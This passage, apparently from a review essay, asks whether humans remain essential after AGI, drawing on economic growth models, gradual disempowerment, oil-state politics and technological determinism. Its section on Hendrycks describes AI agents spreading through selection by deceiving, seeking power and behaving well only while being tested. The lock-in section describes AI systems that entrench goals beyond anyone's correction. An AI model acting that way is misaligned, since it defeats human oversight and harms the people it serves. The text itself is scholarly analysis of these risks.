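Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can keep growing only when either the amount of that work or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays bounded. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

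He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. If machines and people each specialised in different bottlenecks, as comparative advantage might seem to imply, the machines' output would keep growing while the human output stayed fixed and held back growth. It is therefore more efficient for machines to work on the human bottlenecks too, though people may continue alongside them.

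If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = *p*(Q + C)

Q is the total supply of computing power, C is the amount needed to replicate all human workers, and *p* is the output from one more unit of computing power. Before AGI, human skill and machines multiply each other's effect, but afterward their contributions add up, so output of *p*Q would remain without the human part.

This formula also determines wages. A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work she can do. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed C / (Q + C), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

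Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate, eight billion brains would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total. Today's computers are far from that level. He puts their combined total at 10²¹, based on a 2023 source, which is tens of thousands of times less than the total for eight billion brains even at the lower estimate. The comparison is rough, because a machine might do a person's job with far less computation than the person's brain uses.

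Total wages in this economy are at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing exactly what they used to. If they could produce more there than they add to the AGI economy, they would already be there in an efficient market. So their wages must be at least what they were before. He concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for other scarce inputs. He and Barnett disagree mainly about this. Both expect machines to be able to replace human labour, but Barnett thinks land and energy will eventually limit production, while Restrepo expects AGI to help expand their supply.

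The two growth models also differ in how fast the economy grows. In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation makes growth explode because a richer economy builds more machines and finds ideas that improve them. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so output cannot explode unless computing power does. Letting AI do scientific research raises the growth rate in his model, but this limit remains. In both models, an economy that has automated every bottleneck can keep growing without people.

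### Could some bottleneck stay human?

Restrepo's conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* follows from his assumptions, so critics have to challenge those. The conclusion would be wrong if there were some essential task that machines could not do at any finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would then keep a role in production however much computing power grew. The task might be physical, since movement is often harder for machines than calculation. This result describes the kind of task to look for but doesn't show that one exists. Jones and Tonetti's candidates are comforting a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and teaching kindergarten. They expect people to do such work for at least several decades, which doesn't imply that machines will never be able to do it.

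Computing power might also stop growing before machines replace everyone. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though chips built for parallel work kept improving for longer. They also cite an analysis of computer vision tasks that estimated employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are good reasons to expect a slow transition, but people would remain essential permanently only if the slowdown never ended or automation never became cheap enough to replace them.

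Other scarce inputs don't help the causal claim much, because a shortage of them could limit growth even in an economy that didn't need people. Thompson and colleagues note that rare earth minerals could limit growth, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI cannot create more land.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed", because somebody has to check the machines' work. It argues that when AI output grows faster than people can verify it, the economy fills with work that looks useful but drains real capital. People would still be needed to set goals, verify results and take on liability. This could well describe the next few years, but it would hold permanently only if machines remained unable to check one another's work reliably. Restrepo's first assumption rules that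 out, because checking is a kind of work. Neither model can show which view of verification is right. Firms could also skip the checks. Production would then continue, but much of the output would be worthless, so people might be essential only to its quality.

Some work may stay human because customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which gets its value from human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that such preferences are as firm as they seem. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Even if he is wrong, the causal claim fails, because Thompson and colleagues show that an economy could grow indefinitely without any increase in such work, provided machines could do enough of the rest. Humans would be essential to athletics but not to running power stations.

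### Are people more than their tasks?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* to measuring people by tasks at all. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. OpenAI similarly defines AGI by its performance at most economically valuable work.

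Vallor argues that these definitions treat a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. If that were all a human was, a machine that completed more tasks would surpass us, but the definitions assume what the argument was supposed to show. They also leave out everything that has no market price or clear solution. She says a parent who looks for the most efficient way to play with a child is "doing it wrong".

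Vallor is right that outperforming people at paid work doesn't make a machine more than human, and it doesn't show that a world without people would lack nothing. But the causal claim about production is narrower. It concerns only whether machines can do what is necessary to produce things like electricity, food or chips, and a power station doesn't need its operators to feel anything. She also wants AI to take over environmental cleanup and help maintain infrastructure.

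Her objection is stronger against the way economists list tasks. A job can depend on judgement that nobody has listed as a task, and a count of automated tasks would then exaggerate how replaceable the worker is. Hinton's forecast about radiologists seems to have gone wrong in roughly this way. A better test is to remove the worker and see whether the result is still as good. This would measure what the job contributes to production, though not what the work meant to the person doing it.

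### How much AI research still depends on people

AI research is an important case because machines that could improve themselves might remove the other bottlenecks much sooner. According to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Anthropic says that Claude writes around 80% of the company's code. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how many people the company could do without. If progress is limited by how well people choose what to build and check the result, they could be as indispensable as they were before the code was automated.

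A person's presence in the process can be equally misleading. Thomas Cao, who teaches technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they don't have time to check what AI agents have done. A count of human involvement would include these engineers, but removing them would change little. Cao suggests measuring how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is, which would be a better guide to whether their oversight still has any effect.

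AI agents can improve other models by reasoning more about how to train them, but in one study this clearly worked only on easier benchmarks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after its initial training. It measured the agents' extra computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Each extra point took about 3.7 million tokens on a test of school mathematics and 0.9 million on a programming test. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance.

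The agents used the extra computation to refine their initial strategy instead of finding a better one. In this setting, choosing a strategy was a weak link that more computation couldn't fix. A human researcher might have supplied a better strategy, but a more capable agent might have too, so the result doesn't show that choosing a strategy requires a human.

Slow progress in AI research wouldn't prove that an automated economy would need people either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers several possible bottlenecks besides human labour, including data and the computing power for experiments, training and running the models. If experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run them, and it would wait just as long without any human researchers.

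## Whether governments and institutions would need people

An economy that could produce everything without workers would still have governments, courts, armies and news media, and the causal claim might hold for them. A government needs staff, taxpayers who file honestly, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. This dependence gives ordinary people some influence over whoever governs them. If AI ended that dependence, people could lose their influence while the institutions carried on much as before.

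### Being needed as a source of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence step by step because economies, states and cultures stop needing them. This could happen without any AI rebelling or even disobeying its user.

The argument starts from two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. They influence institutions deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions depend on them, so those who run an institution can't ruin the people who do its work without harming the institution. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because every institution so far has depended on people.

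States depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. A government that relies on taxes does better when its people are educated and productive, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or join a coup.

Culture depends on people to hold and pass on ideas. A belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models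 from other companies. The example shows how easily machines reproduce a pattern, but people wrote those posts and stories, so it is still far from a culture without people.

The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people, because competition pushes firms and states to delegate to it, as Aguirre also argues. Governments have another reason to delegate, since AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build their own power bases if they stayed under control.

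When people lose influence over one system, their influence over the others weakens too. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to restore people's influence over one system can also reduce their influence over another. If the state supports everyone who has lost their job, they keep their purchasing power, but the government gains power over them because they depend on it for income and it no longer depends on its citizens for taxes.

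Kulveit and colleagues write that at the end of this process, people could no longer command resources or influence events, and might be unable to feed themselves. They call this an existential catastrophe.

The argument requires the causal claim to be false, because people whom the state still needed would keep their influence over it. It also requires that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues make a very strong version of this claim, writing that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". If institutions also serve people for other reasons, people who were no longer needed would lose some of their influence but perhaps not all of it.

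### Losing influence or losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence. Crime might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms in a world that is rich overall. The competition for land and energy that worried Smith could cause this, as could neglect of supply chains for goods that only humans use.

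Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and tribes have stronger links with one another. Yet their cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues object to it even if living standards never fall, because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends. Their objection depends on a view about who should decide the future or whose values should guide it, and evidence about institutions can't establish that view.

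Relative disempowerment also needn't become absolute. In a vastly larger economy, a tiny share of output could keep everyone comfortable. Whether people received that share would depend on whether those with power had a reason to let them have it.

### The evidence from oil states

Oil-rich states offer a way to test whether rulers neglect people they don't need. Political scientists call a state a "rentier state" if it is funded largely by rents, such as oil revenue, that only a few of its people help to produce. If governments are responsive because they need their people, these states should be less democratic than similar states funded by taxes.

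In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested this on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He estimated how oil reliance was related to democracy five years later, after accounting for a country's income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it was an established member of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic it already was. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 loses about 1.5 points on the democracy scale because of its oil.

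Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the rentier theory, since farming employs many people and brings the government little rent.

Taxes provide a more direct test. Ross found that states which raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic. Including these taxes in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxation may explain about a sixth of it. Much of the rest might come from rulers spending oil money on internal security or on patronage, which suggests that they still need people to stay quiet. Oil could therefore harm democracy even if rulers' loss of the need for taxpayers had little to do with it. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

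Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubt that oil has this effect at all. Oil states may differ from other states in ways that nobody has measured, and reliance on oil may be a result of bad government, since oil makes up more of an economy when rulers wreck its other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore built datasets running from 1800 to 2006 and compared countries with their own past. This method, called country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography. They found no evidence that resource wealth makes countries less democratic. Ross also reported in a footnote to his paper that oil had no significant effect when he used fixed effects.

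Andersen and Ross reply that Haber and Menaldo wrongly assume a constant link between oil and democracy over two centuries. The objection is reasonable, because oil was worth little to any government for much of the nineteenth century. If oil frees rulers from needing their people only when the rulers collect the revenue, an average over the whole period could hide the effect.

Ross later defended the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. *Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross's review of the research, finds robust evidence for this, though it may not hold everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

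Together, these studies suggest that oil income can help rulers who already ignore their people stay in power. They give much less reason to think that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people lowers the country's democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. He notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

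### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the oil analogy to AI. Drago and Laine argue that powerful people invest in ordinary people because they get something in return. A government builds schools because educated citizens earn more, and a firm offers family leave because it attracts better staff.

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace workers with AI from the bottom up, first by ending hiring for junior jobs and then by laying off increasingly senior staff. They call this "pyramid replacement". Once AGI did the work, wealth would come from machines, and those in power would have as little reason to invest in people as the rulers of an oil state do. The existing hierarchy might also become permanent, because talent and effort would no longer help anyone to rise.

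AI could weaken people's position much more than oil has. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace them as well. Oil also leaves other industries needing workers. Drago and Laine count Norway among the rentier states, but according to Ross's figures its fuel exports were only about 13% of GDP in 1995. Norway's democracy survived oil money, but Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so its survival doesn't show whether a democracy would last if the government didn't need its people.

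In other respects AI might be less dangerous than oil. Oil revenue often goes straight to the government from foreign buyers, while the profits from AI would go first to companies. A government that wanted the money would have to tax the owners, who could demand a say in return, as taxpayers have done before. This might keep the government responsive to most of the population if shares in AI companies were widely held, but only to a few people if they held nearly all the shares.

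The analogy with oil states is close enough to justify taking the danger seriously but too loose to predict what would happen to a particular country. No state has ever stopped needing people altogether, so oil states can show only what happens when rulers need people somewhat less.

### Property without usefulness

Retirees seem to be a counterexample to the argument. Many of them live for decades without working, and governments don't usually seize their houses or cancel their pensions. They are safe because the law protects what they own and what others owe them. If people owned shares in AI companies, or had a legal right to an income, the law could protect everyone in the same way.

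Owners of AI would have some reason to support such laws even if they had no sympathy for the unemployed, because they rely on property rights too. A government that took the savings of people without jobs might take a company's data centres next.

The reply is that laws protect people only if someone enforces them. Today's workers expect to retire, so they have a personal interest in protecting pensions. Retirees vote, and many have working children who would object if the state stopped paying. The judges and police who enforce retirees' rights will grow old too. In a fully automated economy, there might be no workers with an interest in protecting people who don't work, and no need for human judges or police. People could still vote, but a government that didn't need their taxes or cooperation would lose less by ignoring the result. Machines built to uphold the law might protect people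 without having a personal interest in doing so, but someone would have to build and maintain them that way.

The fear of setting a precedent is also a weaker deterrent to seizing people's property than it seems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights before. If AI owners could tell that a seizure was aimed only at people with no economic power, they might not feel threatened by it. They would feel even safer if they controlled the government.

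Property may not preserve influence even when nobody seizes it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Owning land was not enough when new wealth grew faster elsewhere. This is relative disempowerment, since a family can lose its power over the country and still live well on its rents. The example is more encouraging for someone worried about starvation than for someone who wants humans to steer the future.

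The retirement analogy therefore shows that people can live securely without being useful, but not that they could if the people enforcing the law weren't useful either.

### What officials do besides obey

So far the argument has assumed that AI could run a government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi dispute this, arguing that AGI won't produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They criticise the idea that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's orders and that human officials distort them. If that were right, obedient machines would be better than people. Farrell and Shalizi think the idea helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal government. Someone close to the project told one of them that firing national security experts wouldn't be a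 problem because AGI would arrive in 2026.

They argue that officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, had to balance stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. An optimiser needs to know how much of one goal to give up for more of the other, and there is no objective way to find out. Such choices come up at every level, so the people at the top can't make them all in advance.

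Officials also coordinate without orders from above. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this "mutual adjustment" and thought central coordination might be only a small part of the total. If so, an AI that perfectly transmitted the leader's commands would still leave most of the coordination undone.

Farrell and Shalizi's remaining point is that an official can use a case the rules didn't foresee to rethink what a rule is for, while an algorithm is more likely to force the case into a category it learned in training, perhaps with great confidence. They argue that all statistical models have this weakness to some extent, because doing well on average means doing worse in rare situations. An AI that summarised public comments on a proposed law would probably find the common complaints but could miss the one letter describing a problem nobody had thought of.

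They also doubt that AI would give rulers the control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated the statistics their superiors judge them by, and they could also manipulate the documents that an AI system reads. States that repress dissent also suppress the behaviour an AI could learn from to predict unrest. If rulers can't get reliable information any other way, they may go on needing people to tell them the truth, which would be a further kind of dependence besides taxes and soldiers.

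Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could completely automate some bureaucratic processes. They limit their main conclusion to any plausible AGI "descended from current technologies", which leaves open whether the human contributions they describe would survive much stronger AI.

Noticing unusual cases seems the task least likely to keep needing people. People also overlook rare cases and learn mostly from common ones. A machine would need to recognise that something was odd, then investigate it or ask for help. Current systems may do this badly, but a trade-off between performance on common and rare cases doesn't imply that machines will always handle rare cases worse than people do.

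Machines could also take over mutual adjustment. AI agents representing different departments might bargain, share information and revise their plans. Lindblom argued that coordination doesn't all come from the centre, but that gives no reason to think the parties have to be human.

Choosing between incommensurable goals is different because there is no correct answer for either a more intelligent machine or a human official to find. Following the political scientist Herbert Simon, Farrell and Shalizi say that officials "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. A machine could do that too, and the agency would keep running. But the machine might have no right to decide how much help the unemployed should give up for the sake of a stronger economy. The human contribution most likely to survive stronger AI therefore supports the authority claim much better than the causal claim.

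Farrell comes close to saying this in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a commentary on the essay. He says supporters of DOGE want officials to respond to the people at the top, while other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Obedient AI could be enough for the first purpose but useless for the second, so whether a bureaucracy needs people depends on whom it is supposed to serve.

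### Signs that an institution still depends on people

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the human share of widely consumed media and the complexity of legislation. These would show how fast AI was spreading, but not whether an institution could do without its remaining people, since some might be approving decisions without influencing them. As with jobs, it is better to ask what would stop if people withdrew.

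| Institution | Sign that it still depends on people | Sign that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Revenue would collapse if people stopped working | People pay taxes, but from money the state gave them |
| Army and police | An operation fails if officers refuse to take part | Officers sign orders that machines carry out |
| Courts and agencies | Human reviewers often change decisions, and later decisions improve as a result | An official's name appears on every decision |
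| Legislature | Members can explain AI-drafted bills, and sometimes reject them | Elections take place on schedule |
| Companies | A strike halts production | The company employs many people |
| Culture | Ideas fade when people lose interest in them | People publish more than ever |

Strikes, mass resignations and refusals to obey orders are especially informative because they directly test how much governments and institutions depend on people. If strikes that once shut down a ministry now only slowed it down, that would be a clearer warning than a fall in staff numbers. A lack of unrest proves little, since people may be content or may have learned that protest no longer works.

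These signs measure whether an institution needs people, not whether it treats them well. The best evidence against Kulveit and colleagues would be a country that had stopped needing its citizens but still educated them, obeyed court rulings in their favour and changed its policies when they voted for different ones. It would have to keep doing this for a long time, even when it was expensive.

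## Whether human choices shape the distant future

Even if companies and governments no longer needed people, people might still have decided what the machines were for. The causal claim that human choices shape the distant future would be false if that future turned out much the same whatever people decided, either because technology follows a fixed course or because competition keeps undoing their choices.

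### Does technology follow a fixed course?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, and that AI that fully replaces workers is one of them. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. On this view, people can delay these technologies but not prevent them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

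Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact have also developed similar institutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, as Spain did.

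These cases show that no particular inventor is essential. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But his substitute was another person who wanted to make aluminium. Such cases can't show what would happen if people generally decided against a technology, and a list of inventions made twice leaves out any that people considered but chose not to develop.

The Aztec comparison also depends on which outcome we care about. Barnett and colleagues mention that the Aztecs and the Spanish had different languages, customs and gods. Those differences hardly matter for predicting whether a society will irrigate its fields, but matter a great deal for predicting what it will value. People in North and South Korea have known about much the same technologies since the countries separated, but they live very differently. *Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong,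 summarises a similar critique that determinism leaves room for historical accidents and that technology's outcomes diverge.

People may be able to choose even the order of inventions. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others (differential technology development). The order matters because a defence is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon it protects against. Kulveit objects that the determinist argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together, and a civilisation that could form intentions and carry them out could choose its technologies. This possibility undermines the claim that the future is already fixed, though it doesn't show that people will learn to coordinate in time.

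### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues reply to some obvious counterexamples. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal, gas and oil could do the same job for a similar price. Many countries did build nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. They say human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. After these replies, they are claiming only that people can't permanently forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.

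The research organisation AI Impacts looks for harder cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. The project excludes technologies that people dropped as unprofitable. One case is geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

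AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also cites human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. It is hard for determinists to explain why governments didn't use these trials to speed up the first Covid vaccines, since getting one even a few weeks sooner would have been worth a great deal immediately.

Still, none of these technologies would have let one country dominate another. A cooler climate benefits countries that didn't pay for it, so a country that refuses geoengineering doesn't fall behind. Nuclear weapons are a better test, with mixed results. Many states could build them but haven't, and South Africa dismantled its own. But nine states have them, and several of the states that abstain rely on American protection.

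People could plausibly delay AI that replaces workers, but it is much less plausible that every country would refuse it forever. A delay would give people time to choose what kind of AI to build. Whether their choice matters in the long run depends on whether it would last.

### Selection without a chooser

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks gives a reason to think human choices would not shape the distant future. He argues that natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents would meet all three if users customised them for different purposes, developers built new versions from old ones, and customers copied whatever worked best.

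Hendrycks imagines companies telling their AI agents not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The less responsible company's agents have more options and usually do better, so other companies copy them. AI that deceives people or seeks power can therefore become common without anyone wanting it. He calls these agents "selfish", meaning only that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever they intend.

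A small advantage in copying can be enough for one kind of agent to almost entirely replace another. Suppose 99% of agents are scrupulous at first, but in each generation the scrupulous ones leave 1% fewer copies than the others. After 1,000 generations, only about 0.4% of agents would be scrupulous. A thousand human generations take more than 20,000 years, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass in minutes. If he is right, the first designers' intentions could stop mattering within the designers' lifetimes.

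But selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Dogs became friendly to people because people kept the friendly ones, and customers might select AIs in the same way. Hendrycks replies that an agent may only need to seem useful, and that a clever one could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which emitted less during emissions tests than on the road. People would also no longer do the selecting if AIs chose which AIs to build next.

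The argument's weakest assumption is that the competition would continue. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it. Exact copying could also remove the variation that selection needs. He expects variety to persist because specialised agents do better and a varied population copes better with change, but an institution without rivals could give up those benefits. Selection would then stop, and the institution's goals at that point might last for a very long time.

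### How an institution could keep its goals

Lock-in occurs when some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe the long-term future as currently "unpredictable and undetermined" but argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. They argue that AGI could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, and that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

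Human institutions struggle to preserve their original aims because their founders die. Successors reinterpret the founders' words, pursue their own ambitions or face situations the founders never imagined. With AGI, founders could supplement a written constitution with an AI system that had learned their values in detail, and the institution could consult it whenever a new case came up. If human minds could be uploaded, the institution could even store the founders themselves.

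Error correction would keep the record intact. Suppose an institution stores three copies of each piece of data and regularly restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same interval is about 3 in 10¹². With five copies, the chance that at least three are corrupted is about 1 in 10¹⁷. These figures assume that failures are independent, so the copies would have to be stored far apart and on different hardware.

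Even a perfect record of goals has no effect unless someone acts on it. AI systems could enforce the stored goals, check one another's decisions and restart from a saved state if their behaviour began to drift. They wouldn't grow old or need to train successors. If they also controlled enough military and economic power, no rival could force them to change.

Several things could still break the lock-in:

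- The AI might have misunderstood the founders' values. Error correction would preserve that mistake as faithfully as everything else.
- All the copies might share a flaw that an attacker or an unusual situation could exploit, so that they failed together.
- A rival could grow stronger, or a civilisation from elsewhere could arrive.
- The founders might have told the institution to change its goals if it found good reasons to, and it might find some.

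Distance may be another difficulty, since messages between settlements in different galaxies would take millions of years to arrive. The settlements could stay alike without communicating if each kept exact copies of the same goals, but if one settlement's goals did change, the others might be unable to correct it in time.

Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, regards lock-in as a weak point in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only informal notes by Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote the paper on AGI and lock-in, which partly fills that gap. But even if something is technically feasible, we still don't know how likely anyone is to build it, or how likely it is to work the first time.

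If lock-in did work, humans could be essential only at the start. Different founders would have produced a different future, so nothing else could have substituted for their choice. Afterwards, people might live for millions of years under goals they could no longer affect. Lock-in also weakens the case for determinism, because a world that was certain to build AGI could still end up in very different permanent states depending on who built it and with what goals. Even a short delay could have permanent effects if it changed the builders or the goals.

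### How long influence lasts

Suppose the influence of a present choice has a probability *p* of surviving each century. Influence here means a difference that the people choosing could have foreseen, which excludes the accidental effects that almost any action has. The probability that the influence survives *n* centuries is then *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of surviving each century | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
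|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | About 2 in 10⁴⁴ | Effectively zero |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.37 | Effectively zero |
| 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

If the influence of human choices has a 99% chance of surviving each century, a rate few human institutions have achieved, it has practically no chance of lasting a million years. At 99.9999% a century, it would very probably last a million years but not a billion. To have a 99% chance of lasting a trillion years, it could face a risk of only about one in a trillion each century.

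These results depend heavily on the assumption that the risk stays constant. Institutions may be fragile at first and become more secure as they eliminate their rivals. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, influence would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. The calculation also assumes that lost influence never returns, although people have revived old ideas after long neglect.

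Uncertainty about *p* matters even more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that lock-in will give a survival rate of 0.999999, and a 90% chance that the rate will be 0.99. To find the chance that influence lasts a million years, she should calculate it for each rate and then average the results, weighted by their probabilities. This gives about 1 in 10, whereas averaging the rates first gives about 5 in 10⁴⁰. Almost all of her expected influence over the distant future comes from the possibility that lock-in works. So someone who doubts that lock-in will work, but isn't certain, can't dismiss the idea that present choices have very long-lasting effects.

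Human extinction would be permanent even without an institution to maintain it. If nobody else would take humanity's place, a decision that prevents extinction shapes the distant future, even if no human value or institution lasts more than a few centuries.

### Who would fill the gap?

Another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation. Whether it would have time depends on how hard it is for intelligence like ours to evolve. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models life as passing through a series of "hard steps". A step is hard if it would take much longer, on average, than the whole time available. On Earth, the time available is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain before the planet becomes uninhabitable for complex life.

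The model lets us estimate the chance that human-level intelligence would evolve again if humans died out. If the last step to it takes 5.4 billion years on average, the chance of repeating that step in 1.1 billion years is about 18%. If it takes ten times as long, the chance is about 2%. If the step is easy, perhaps because apes or other clever animals would survive us, another civilisation could be very likely.

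We can't infer how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that humans did. Only an intelligent species can ask the question, so we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if it almost never does. Whether another species could replace us also depends on what caused our extinction. A disease that killed only humans would leave other animals to evolve, but an AI that killed us might also destroy them or prevent them from developing technology.

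Civilisations from elsewhere could also take humanity's place. Hanson and colleagues model what they call "grabby" aliens, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control, stop new civilisations like ours from appearing there, and die out only if other grabby aliens displace them. The model's three unknowns are how quickly the chance of such a civilisation appearing rises over time, how common these civilisations are, and how fast they expand. The researchers estimate these from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, the date at which humans appeared, and the absence of any visibly altered region in our sky.

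Aliens would explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if planets around them are habitable, most advanced life should appear long after us. But if grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours has to appear before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Because we see no sign of these aliens, the researchers infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. The faster aliens expand, the sooner they arrive after their light does, so they would already control most of the places from which someone could see them.

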